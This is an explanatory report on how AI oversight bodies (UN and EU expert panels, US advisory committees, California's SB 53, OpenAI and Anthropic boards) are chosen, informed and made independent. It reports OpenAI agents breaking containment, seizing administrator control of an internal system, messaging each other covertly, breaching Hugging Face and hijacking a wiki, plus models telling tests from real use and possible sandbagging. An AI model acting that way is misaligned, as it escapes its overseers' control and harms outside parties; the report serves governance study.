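Governments take advice from committees of outside experts, most of whom keep their jobs at universities or nonprofits. Some committees only summarise the evidence, while others recommend policies. The European Union also allows one committee to send formal alerts to its AI regulator, which must act on them or close them.

### Summarising the evidence

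The governments that met at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 commissioned the International AI Safety Report. It reviews research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it carries and how to reduce them, but does not recommend policies. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 100 experts worked on each of its two full editions, published in January 2025 and February 2026. An advisory panel nominated by about 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN comments on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide what goes in. If researchers disagree, the writers can describe the disagreement without negotiating wording that everyone accepts.

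The 2026 edition warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. It also counted 12 companies that had published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report, two short updates had come out in the autumn between the editions.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does similar work for all 193 member states. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Members serve three-year terms (The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*), and their role is scientific, not regulatory (Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*). Maria Ressa, a journalist who chairs the panel with Bengio, said it required broad scientific consensus before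 including a finding (The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026)), which is a stricter test than the Safety Report's.

The panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) describes its purpose as giving member states a shared evidence base. This evidence is most useful to countries that cannot test models themselves, which the panel found includes most countries, even rich ones. According to WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026), the panel also found more than 40 AI governance frameworks and sets of ethical guidelines worldwide, but people rarely test whether they work.

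The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is due to publish its next annual report for a second Global Dialogue in May 2027, and plans shorter briefs on fast-moving subjects in between, according to its *Preliminary Report* page. The first brief, published on 21 September, analysed the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI had disclosed about two months earlier. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that the panel counted around 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files through a tool not designed for communication between agents. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system.

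The brief distinguished what the incident showed from what more capable agents might do later, and did not predict a severe loss of control. But it suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, which is close to a view on who should act. A committee that only summarises evidence will find it hard to stay neutral on policy, because choosing which evidence to emphasise already favours some policies.

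On the same day, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must remain under human control and called on governments to explore a new international institution to set standards and verify compliance. The brief probably did not cause the declaration, since diplomats usually negotiate such declarations well in advance, though some may have seen the panel's findings early.

Bengio also sits on the EU's scientific panel, so if all three bodies give the same warning, a minister should treat it as somewhat less than three independent opinions.

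### Recommending policy in Washington

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs most committees that advise the US government. An agency must give each committee a charter, balance its membership and announce its meetings. The meetings and their records must normally be open to the public. The committees can only advise unless a law or the president gives them more authority.

The best known of these committees is the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Presidents create it by executive order, so its members and priorities change with each administration. In April 2024 President Biden's council published a report on AI in scientific research that recommended giving many more researchers access to computing power and data. President Trump created a new council in January 2025 and named its first members in March 2026. Most came from the technology industry,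 including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. These members can tell the president what AI companies can do, but their own companies sell products that stricter rules would affect.

The Department of Homeland Security's Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board advised on the use of AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. The department announced the board in April 2024 with 22 members, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, along with civil rights leaders, academics and elected officials. That November, the department published a framework, developed with the board, that proposed voluntary responsibilities for everyone from cloud providers to power plant operators.

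The board lasted about nine months. On Trump's first day back in office, in January 2025, the acting homeland security secretary ended the membership of every advisory committee in the department, citing misuse of resources and the need to put national security first. Because the order covered all the committees, it is little evidence of what officials thought of the AI board's advice. It also removed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, who were still investigating how Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone companies. This was arguably the greater loss, since a new committee may find it harder to resume an investigation than to write another voluntary framework.

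The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies gives the European Commission policy recommendations, on request or on its own initiative. In November 2026, the group published *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. The Commission can ignore the group's advice, as the White House can ignore advice from the president's council.

### How an EU alert reaches the regulator

Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. The Act also created a scientific panel to help with enforcement. According to the Commission, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, which has 60 members on renewable two-year terms. It mostly gives ordinary advice, such as how to evaluate models or which ones to classify as posing systemic risk, but it also has the unusual power to issue a "qualified alert".

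Members of the EU's scientific panel may start preparing an alert without waiting for the AI Office to ask, for example if one of them learns that a widely used model can be prompted to plan attacks on hospital networks. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, which reproduces the AI Act's text, the panel needs reason to suspect either that the model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that it meets the conditions for a systemic-risk model. The Act presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training took more than 10^25 operations, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains. The alert must give the facts, the panel's reasons and a contact at the company.

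More than half the panel must then vote for the alert, or at least 31 members if all 60 seats are filled. The European Commission set out this procedure in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). The AI Office has two weeks to process a complete alert. If it asks for more information, the alert does not count as complete until that information arrives. The Office then either informs a board of member state representatives and starts formal measures, or closes the alert.

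If it acts, the Office has three main powers:

- It can have the Commission demand documents and information from the company.
- It can evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the Commission to request access to the model, including its source code, and to appoint members of the panel as evaluators. A company that refuses access faces a fine.
- It can request changes. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can ask a company to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It can also ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are requests in name only, because the Act allows fines for ignoring them.

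The Office can use all three without an alert. An alert lets the panel force a decision, but not determine what the decision is. That is more power than OpenAI's wellbeing council had, since the company never had to answer it, but much less than the power to delay a release. Oddly, the regulation requires the Office to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for information about a company, but not when it closes an alert.

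Confidentiality rules could also make voting awkward. To get confidential documents, a panel member leading a task needs the backing of a third of the panel and the agreement of the AI Office, and only that member and up to two colleagues may then read them. If an alert rested on such documents, most of the people voting on it would have to trust those members' description of the evidence.

### No known alert so far

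No alert had been reported by early December 2026. The European Commission's account of the panel's 23 November meeting, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, does not mention one. An unpublished alert is possible, because the rules let the Commission withhold the panel's opinions to protect business secrets or the EU's strategic interests.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts from August 2025 until its full enforcement powers began a year later. But it did not open the call for members until June 2025, and it announced the appointments on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, so there was no panel to send alerts for the first ten of those twelve months.

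By the time the panel was working, the AI Office could act without an alert from it. In August the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping human control, and then contributed questions to further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office asked both companies to list every case in which a model had broken containment, and to say whether it had affected the EU and what they had changed since. The Office was already investigating the Hugging Face breach, so the lack of an alert about it is weak evidence that the panel is timid.

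The law may also fit such incidents badly. OpenAI never released the internal model mainly responsible for the breach, and The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that some of the Act's duties begin only when a company puts a model on the market. The Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duty to manage systemic risks applies from the start of a large training run, but legal experts interviewed for the same article disagreed about how far the Office's powers reach before release. The wording on alerts does not require a model to be on the market, so the panel could probably send an alert about an unreleased one. The Office could not usefully recall such a model, but it might ask for better containment.

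An alert could be more useful in a case like the hijacked wiki. Outside researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki, and neither the company nor the AI Office had noticed the takeover. Panel members who work in the same field may hear of such a discovery before officials do. The response would then depend on the Office's staff. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks resources, expertise and political backing.

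### From California's report to a state law

California offers the clearest case of expert advice followed by a law on frontier AI. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut those models down and to hire outside auditors every year. It would also have let the state sue developers over severe harm. Newsom asked a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to help develop a better approach.

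The group published a draft in March 2025, took public comments and released *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that June. The report set out principles and did not support or oppose any bill. In July Scott Wiener, the state senator who had written SB 1047, added broad transparency rules to a smaller bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September.

| What the working group advised | What SB 53 requires | Outcome |
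|---|---|---|
| Make developers open about safety, security and testing before release | Large developers publish a safety framework and follow it; developers publish a report with each new frontier model | Adopted |
| Make them open about how they get training data and how their models affect people after release | Nothing comparable, though a separate 2024 law covers training data | Left out |
| Encourage outside evaluation, and protect researchers who test models in good faith | Large developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but need not use any; no new protection for researchers | Weakened |
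| Protect whistleblowers, with broad coverage worth considering | Protection for employees whose work involves the most serious risks; an anonymous reporting channel at large developers | Adopted narrowly |
| Have developers report harmful incidents to the government | Reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Adopted narrowly |
| Combine several measures to decide whom the rules cover, and keep them up to date | A threshold of 10^26 training operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue; yearly advice from a state department on updates | Partly adopted |

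Legislators weakened the provisions on outside evaluation the most. A version of the bill from that summer would have required independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed this requirement before the final vote. A company can now comply by reporting that no outsider tested its model.

The incident rules count a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. As far as anyone knows, the Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so it would have to qualify under another category, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The working group had wanted incident reports partly so that governments could learn about unexpected harms, but a list of serious events written in advance will miss some of them.

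Legislators went partly against the group's advice on thresholds. The group thought that thresholds based on a developer's general characteristics, such as size, were usually undesirable, and that computing power worked best in combination with other measures. SB 53 combines computing power with revenue, which spares small companies some paperwork but gives a small company with a dangerous model lighter duties than a large company with the same model.

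### What else shaped SB 53

Much of the law predates the report. By the end of February 2025, before the working group had published a draft, SB 53 contained whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. Both came from SB 1047, which had also included requirements for published safety plans and incident reports, as well as the threshold of 10^26 operations.

Federal politics also affected SB 53. Congress was considering a ban on state AI laws, but the Senate rejected it 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025, and Wiener expanded his bill about a week later. The largest developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, and the EU's code of practice, finished that month, called for similar documents. SB 53 was therefore less of a burden on them than SB 1047 would have been. Anthropic endorsed it, while several industry groups lobbied against it.

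The working group probably had its greatest influence on Newsom. He vetoed Wiener's first bill, and a year later he signed the second, which cites the group he had set up. The report gave him an expert case for regulation based on transparency, and made it harder for him to reject a bill that mostly followed it. He might have signed anyway, since the new bill had dropped the shutdown requirement and the audits. To separate these explanations, one would need to know which terms his staff told Wiener's office they could accept, and whether those terms came from the report.

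### Why a paper trail is still not proof

In California, the report, each version of the bill and the votes are public and dated, so anyone can check which ideas appeared first and which ones legislators removed. Nobody can do this for OpenAI's plan for erotic chat, because the company did not publish its council's advice or the earlier versions of its decision. The California law's influence on OpenAI can also be traced, since the company wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to comply with SB 53.

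But a law can match a committee's advice without having been influenced by it. Experts who want to be useful recommend things that legislators might pass, and both may have taken the idea from the same earlier bill. Politicians also cite reports to justify what they had already decided. The dates rule out influence on the first whistleblower provisions, but for other provisions they can at most make it more likely. Better evidence would be a provision that first appeared after the report, had no precursor in SB 1047, and was resisted by someone who later cited the report as a reason for giving way. None of the main provisions clearly meets all three conditions.

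Counting adopted recommendations can also understate a committee's influence. Its greatest effect may be to persuade a government to drop a bad idea, which would not appear in any statute.

### Do committees slow and dilute technical advice?

Engineers at a frontier company can tell the chief executive about an alarming finding the next day, while a committee has to find a date, share drafts and satisfy members who disagree. The EU took almost a year to choose its panel. The UN panel warned that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act, yet the panel's own demand for broad consensus makes it wait for clear evidence. Its members can also sound more cautious than the people closest to the technology. On the day of the September brief, several of them warned against apocalyptic talk about AI, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’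 rhetoric on risks*.

The brief was cautious, but it still concluded that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". The panel behind it includes an executive at Google DeepMind. A government can more easily dismiss one worried researcher as an alarmist than 40 experts from 37 countries who had to agree. Bengio made a related point at the same event, saying that "someone else can also shout very loudly". He wanted scientists to separate what they know from what they can only plausibly extrapolate.

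Committees can also reduce the delay. The UN panel released its brief as an advance unedited version, and the Safety Report published updates between editions. The EU panel needs only a majority to issue an alert, so a minority cannot block one. Its rules must also provide for voting by silence, in which a proposal normally passes unless members object. If the panel may use this procedure for alerts, it could send one in days.

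The objection is strongest for emergencies. A committee of 60 part-time experts could not have stopped the Hugging Face breach while it was happening, and governments should not rely on one for that. The objection is weaker for legislation. California's working group took about nine months, but SB 53 was before legislators months before the final report came out, so the report does not seem to have delayed the law much. The dilution, such as the loss of the audits, happened in the legislature after the experts had finished.

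## How members are chosen and what makes them independent

OpenAI, Anthropic and the European Union mean different things when they call people who oversee or advise on AI independent. Anthropic's trustees own no shares in the company. The EU's scientific panel excludes people with ties to AI developers. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists Adam D'Angelo as an independent director, although his company, Quora, runs a chatbot app that offers OpenAI's models.

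### Four conditions

Overseers face several kinds of pressure, and protecting them from one does little about the others. It is therefore easier to judge independence as four separate conditions:

- The member has no financial stake, so a fall in the organisation's value costs them nothing.
- The organisation they oversee has no power to appoint or remove them.
- They have no other job that gives them a reason to favour or oppose the organisation.
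- They can disagree publicly with a particular decision without asking permission or losing their seat.

| Member | No financial stake | Overseen organisation cannot appoint or remove | No conflicting job | Free to disagree publicly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Unlikely, as OpenAI pays staff partly in equity | No | No | No |
| OpenAI's wellbeing council | Not known | No | Mostly yes | Not known |
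| Anthropic's trustees | Yes | Mostly, though they consult Anthropic | Varies | Not known |
| EU scientific panel | Required, for AI developers | Yes | Required, for AI developers | Partly, because of confidentiality rules |

A professor on OpenAI's wellbeing council has a secure job elsewhere, but OpenAI decides who sits on the council. Anthropic's trustees are most clearly independent financially, since Anthropic says they hold no equity, take no share of profits and are paid only for their time and service. It is much less clear whether a trustee could publicly criticise a release, and none is known to have tried.

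Overseers can also have a financial interest through an institution they care about. The OpenAI Foundation owned 26% of OpenAI when the company's restructuring closed in October 2025, and by September 2026 Not For Private Gain valued the foundation's stake at close to $200 billion. If the company lost a tenth of its value, the foundation would lose about $20 billion, equal to 20 years of grants at its announced minimum of $1 billion a year. A director who owns no shares but wants to cure diseases therefore has a charitable reason to dislike a long delay that could lower the company's value.

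### Who picks the members

| Who chooses | Example | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| The chief executive or a designee | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | One year |
| The company | Axon's former ethics board | $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each meeting and travel costs |
| A board of directors | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | No published term |
| Existing members, in consultation with the company | Anthropic's trust | One year under the 2023 design |
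| Ministers or senior officials | Directors of the British and American testing institutes | No term fixed by law |
| Officials, after an open call | The EU's scientific panel | Two years, renewable |
| Governments, after an open call | The UN's scientific panel | Three years |

A chief executive can choose members quickly, but members chosen this way have little independence. Having the board choose them is better only if its directors are independent of management.

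Letting members choose their successors takes the decision away from the company, at least formally. But Anthropic's trustees choose new members "in consultation" with the company, and it is hard to know how much influence that gives it. When Richard Fontaine joined the trust, Anthropic quoted him as saying he had talked with Dario and Daniela Amodei as well as the trust's team. Candidates should meet the people they will oversee, but the trustees would probably hesitate to appoint someone the chief executive had disliked. A group that picks its own successors can also drift from its purpose without anyone outside correcting it.

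Unlike trustees, ministers answer to voters, but they can also remove a scientist for political reasons, as apparently happened to Collin Burns at CAISI. An open call reaches people whom officials have never met, but it is slow, and officials or governments still make the choice. They must also decide whether people from industry should serve. The EU panel excludes them, while the UN panel includes a Google DeepMind executive.

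Term lengths and removal rules affect what members dare to do. Members of Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on disputed posts on Facebook and Instagram, are better protected than members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. Oversight Board members serve three-year terms, renewable twice, and can be removed for breaking the code of conduct but not for how they decide cases.

Pay has to be high enough for members to do the work. At Axon's rates, a member who attended both of the board's usual yearly meetings earned $15,000, which would not buy much of an expert's time. A much larger fee would buy more, but it might also make members reluctant to displease whoever renews their appointments.

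### Balance and conflicts in US federal committees

The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires a committee's membership to be balanced in terms of members' points of view and the work the committee has to do. The Act does not define balance, and courts have disagreed about whether they can enforce it. An agency could appoint ten technology executives, one academic and one union official to a committee on AI and argue that it had included every viewpoint.

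The conflict-of-interest rules for a federal board member depend on whether the member serves as a representative or a special government employee. Representatives speak for an outside group, such as chip makers or a union. Most federal ethics rules do not apply to them, because they are openly there to defend that group's interests. Special government employees are supposed to give their own best judgement. They must disclose their finances, and a criminal law bars them from working on particular matters, such as a contract or an investigation, that would affect their own finances or their employer's. Broad policy advice mostly falls outside this ban, so a chip maker's chief executive could probably recommend that the country build more data centres.

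An official can waive the conflict-of-interest ban for a committee member by certifying in writing that the need for the member's services outweighs the potential conflict. Companies make the same judgement whenever they appoint an overseer with ties to the industry, but they rarely publish their reasons.

### How Anthropic's trustees changed

Anthropic's board chose five trustees in 2023. Three ran charities: Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Kanika Bahl of Evidence Action and Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US. Jason Matheny led RAND, a research organisation that does a lot of national security work. Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, was the only one who mainly did AI safety research.

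Matheny left that December to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work. Christiano left in April 2024 to join the US government's new testing institute. Fontaine, who runs the think tank Center for a New American Security, joined in 2025. He had worked at the National Security Council and the State Department and spent four years on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon.

The trust's membership changed most in 2026. In January, Bahl's and Robinson's terms ended and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined (Anthropic, 2026). Ben Bernanke joined in July, Cuéllar left in August, and Chris Stubbs joined in October.

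As of 21 October, the trustees were Shah (the chair), Fontaine, Bernanke and Stubbs, according to Kahn. The fifth seat was vacant, and no appointment had been reported by early December.

The trust's membership has therefore shifted from charity leaders towards experts in security, economics and science, and it briefly included a lawyer. The trust lost its only alignment researcher much earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writes that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", which is fair judging by the trustees' backgrounds. Financial Express reports that Anthropic's prospectus still includes AI safety in the expertise trustees are meant to have.

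The trustees may not need to be AI researchers to choose good directors. Bernanke knows how institutions behave in a crisis. Stubbs is an experimental physicist who helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating, so he has practice judging whether surprising data are real. But without an alignment specialist among them, the trustees have to rely more on Anthropic's staff to explain what the safety reports they receive leave out. They could easily fix this by appointing a specialist to the vacant seat.

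Some trustees also work closely with the company. Anthropic expects Bernanke to contribute to its economic research and other work. This will probably make him better informed but less detached about the work he helps with.

Cuéllar's departure shows how a trustee can formally meet the conditions and still have a reason to please the company. He had served for about seven months when he became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, reporting to Daniela Amodei, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*. The trust seems to have had only three members, including Cuéllar, that April, when it appointed the director who gave its appointees a majority on the board, which oversees the management he later went to work for.

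There is no evidence that the prospect of a job influenced anything Cuéllar did as a trustee. He may not have considered one until the summer. But other trustees now know that the company hires from the trust, and a trustee who hopes for an executive job has a reason not to quarrel with the president. Anthropic could remove most of this temptation by promising not to hire trustees for, say, two years after they leave, but it would lose some good candidates for both trustee and executive jobs.

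### Paul Christiano's two jobs

In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee. He has now helped oversee two competing companies and advised the government that tests both. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and did foundational work there on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of the models' answers.

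Accounts of his roles differ. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining the boards of both the company and the nonprofit, and described his government job in the past tense. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he is a director of the foundation but only a non-voting observer on the company's board. The foundation's announcement describes him as a current senior technical adviser at CAISI.

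In his government job, Christiano will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations, including those of other companies' models. The OpenAI recusal may have been legally required, because the conflict-of-interest law for federal employees treats the finances of an organisation they direct much like their own. The wider recusal also makes sense, because an unfavourable report on Anthropic's latest model could help OpenAI sell its own.

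This is a serious loss for CAISI, because Christiano had worked there on evaluating frontier models, including capabilities that matter for national security, and the centre has few staff. If its testers cannot tell whether a model failed a task or deliberately underperformed, they can no longer ask him about that model. He can presumably still advise on general standards, though it is unclear whether designing a test that CAISI will later run on every company's models counts as taking part in an evaluation.

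OpenAI's committee also loses information, because Christiano should no longer see CAISI's confidential findings on OpenAI through his government work. He can see such a finding only if OpenAI gives it to the committee, so he cannot warn the other members when management's summary leaves one out. He also cannot use new government results to check a claim that competitors' models are as dangerous as OpenAI's.

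Even after recusing himself, he may remember an unpublished result from earlier testing that bears on a release, and his duty of confidentiality to the government could stop him from mentioning it. Likewise, if he learns at OpenAI about an incident that the company has not disclosed, he probably cannot tell his colleagues at CAISI.

Christiano's announced recusal covers only his work as a government adviser. The committee may have to decide how OpenAI should respond to a critical CAISI report, or how much access to give CAISI's testers. He would then be judging the work or requests of his other employer. The foundation has not announced whether he would recuse himself from those decisions.

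Christiano appears freer to disagree publicly than most overseers. On the day he joined, he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. The foundation appointed him despite these views, which few new directors express about the organisation they are joining.

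But this was a general opinion, and he gave it before reviewing any releases as a committee member. Because the committee's proceedings are confidential, he may be free to warn that AI could escape human control, but not to say so if the committee overruled him about a particular model.

It would also help to know whether he still has any financial interest in OpenAI from his years as an employee. Neither he nor the foundation addressed this when they announced the appointment.

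### Overlapping boards at OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation's power to replace the company's directors is a weaker check if mostly the same people sit on both boards. When OpenAI restructured, seven of the foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board. The eighth, Zico Kolter, chairs the safety committee and attends the company board's meetings as a non-voting observer. OpenAI said the overlap was meant to avoid "fragmented governance".

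In July 2026 OpenAI added two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both of its boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Their banks are important enough customers that OpenAI profiles them on its website, and Not For Private Gain sees this relationship as a possible conflict of interest. Vélez and Vince have useful experience for a company preparing to sell shares to the public. But a bank that depends on OpenAI's models may want better ones soon, and its chief executive can vote on OpenAI's plans.

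Under its agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI was required to have, within a year (by late October 2026), a second director serving only on the foundation's board. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not yet designated one, but its assessment came before Christiano joined. His appointment appears to meet the requirement several weeks early.

The appointment does less to separate the foundation's board from the company's than OpenAI's description of the plan suggested. OpenAI had written that a second foundation director would "transition" to serving only on the foundation's board, which sounds as if a sitting director would give up a seat on the company's board. It appointed a new person instead. If nobody else has left, nine of the foundation's 11 directors (82%) now also direct the company, down from 88% at the restructuring.

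Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors, including Sam Altman, also sit on the company's board. If the other two, Kolter and Christiano, concluded that the company's board had ignored a serious danger and should be replaced, they would need six votes, so at least four directors would have to vote to remove a board they sit on. If the foundation's directors also choose its new members, as directors of nonprofits usually do, the company's own directors hold most of the votes on who will oversee them.

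The Safety and Security Committee is only somewhat more separate. If the four members OpenAI named in 2024 are all still serving, Christiano is the fifth. All of those four except Kolter sit on both boards, so a majority of the people who can delay a release would also be directors of the company that wants to release it.

One benefit of the overlap is that directors who attend the company's meetings hear about problems that a separate board might learn of late or never. Their duties to the two boards should not conflict on safety and security, where only the mission counts, but can conflict on matters the company classes as commercial, such as how quickly to expand into a new market.

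To help manage this conflict, the agreements provide for the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers to give annual training to directors who serve on both boards. Training can remind these directors that they have two sets of duties, but it can't make them eager to vote against plans they approved on the other board. A separate lawyer for the foundation would help more, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the foundation has one. OpenAI could make more of its foundation directors non-voting observers on the company's board, which is a better compromise because observers hear what the company's directors hear but don't approve the plans they later review.

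OpenAI's board must have a majority of independent directors, but it decides for itself whether an outside interest compromises a director's independence. Altman is the only member who works for OpenAI, so the board passes a test based only on employment. Not For Private Gain argues that most of the directors have business ties that could affect their judgement when profit conflicts with the mission.

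### Do the people who know most have the most ties?

Christiano's appointment is the best argument for accepting some conflicts of interest. He is probably better able than any other recent appointee to question OpenAI's account of a misaligned model, but he has connections to OpenAI, Anthropic and the government. Bernanke and Stubbs had fewer ties to AI companies when they joined Anthropic's trust, but had not spent their careers training or testing large models.

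The trade-off is less strict than these examples suggest. Kolter is an academic who specialises in the safety and robustness of machine learning systems, according to Inside Philanthropy. The EU filled its scientific panel with experts who met its requirement to be independent of AI developers. Many researchers at universities and nonprofits could judge a safety report if a company gave them time, pay and access to the evidence.

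People with ties to a company do not necessarily have relevant knowledge. Vélez and Vince are connected to OpenAI as customers, but running a bank does not teach anyone to detect deceptive behavior in a model. The argument that experts inevitably have conflicts can justify Christiano's seat on a safety committee, but not every conflict on the board.

Knowledge of a company also goes out of date. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Much of his more recent experience with frontier models comes from CAISI, and some of it may be confidential. His judgement about alignment is still valuable, but a researcher who left a frontier company last month would know far more about how its current tests go wrong. That researcher would probably also own more shares in the company and have more friends there.

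Most of these problems have remedies. An expert can sell shares, and a company can let someone else make appointments or promise in writing that overseers may publish their disagreements. Conflicting jobs are harder to resolve, because the expert must either give one up or stay out of decisions where their knowledge would be useful. A company that still wants such a person could follow the federal waiver rule and publish its reasons. For Christiano, OpenAI would need to disclose any shares he holds, list the decisions he will stay out of, and name another member with enough technical knowledge to replace him in those decisions.

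## What overseers are told, and whether they can check it

An overseer who owns no shares in a company and doesn't fear losing their seat can still miss a danger nobody told them about. Most overseers of frontier AI companies learn about a model from the people who want to release it, so it matters whether they can find out more than those people choose to tell them.

### Four levels of access

Larkfield, the invented company whose monitor missed 15 of 100 trial attacks, can illustrate how much each level of access adds.

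- Summaries prepared by management: Larkfield's directors read that the monitor "performed well in testing". They don't know about the 15 missed attacks, so they don't ask about them.
- Full reports: the directors find the 15 misses in an appendix. They still see only what Larkfield chose to test and write down.
- The right to question staff: an engineer tells the directors that the monitor's builders had already seen all 100 attacks. The directors learn this only if they can choose whom to speak to and the engineer feels safe answering.
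- The ability to run or commission tests: the directors hire outsiders to try 100 new attacks, and the monitor misses 40.

Overseers are also limited by time and staff. A director may have the right to see every document but only a day a month to read them. Staff can do much of the reading, provided they report to the director rather than to management.

Anthropic's trustees receive full reports before a release, but the company writes them. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee gets briefings from company leaders and has asked for more data. Neither body is publicly known to have commissioned its own test of a model.

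### The directors who dismissed Sam Altman

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the company and could dismiss its chief executive. On 17 November four of the six directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, removed Sam Altman. The board announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it and that this had hindered its work.

Toner gave examples in a podcast interview the following May. She said the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund. She also said he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes worked.

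Some of the directors' evidence came from other executives. Sutskever, who was also chief scientist, later testified that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct. The memo relied heavily on material from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever had not verified all of it himself.

The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's next board. It found in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. It attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the directors had acted without a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. OpenAI published only a summary of the review.

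Altman returned within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. The directors had given the public no examples of what he had done, and many employees stood to make money from a planned share sale that the crisis had put at risk. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed and later joined the Safety and Security Committee.

Directors who depend on a chief executive for information cannot easily tell when it is incomplete. OpenAI's directors could have asked for documents about a launch only if they had known it was coming. When other executives brought them information, the directors found it hard to check because they feared that Altman would undermine them if he found out.

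The directors also had the legal power to remove Altman, and no court overruled them. But they could not keep him out, because the staff and Microsoft could have rebuilt the company elsewhere and left the nonprofit in control of very little. A better-documented case might also have won over some employees, although the share sale would still have given them a reason to want him back.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

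OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's August 2026 *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Months before the breach | Executives rejected two employees' warning about weak monitoring. |
| 12 May | Agents began leaving each other messages on an internal system. |
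| Around 26 May | An internal team saw some of the messages and noticed that agents had reached the internet without permission. |
| 27 June | After a security alert, responders traced the activity to a cyber test. They advised that stopping it was not required. |
| 5–6 July | The internal system had failed, and responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took it offline and repaired it. |
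| 7 July | Cyber tests resumed. |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face. |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced the breach. OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to connect its agents to the breach. It told Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public. |

OpenAI disclosed the breach quickly once it knew that its own agents were responsible. But it had missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some of these warnings could have prompted an earlier response.

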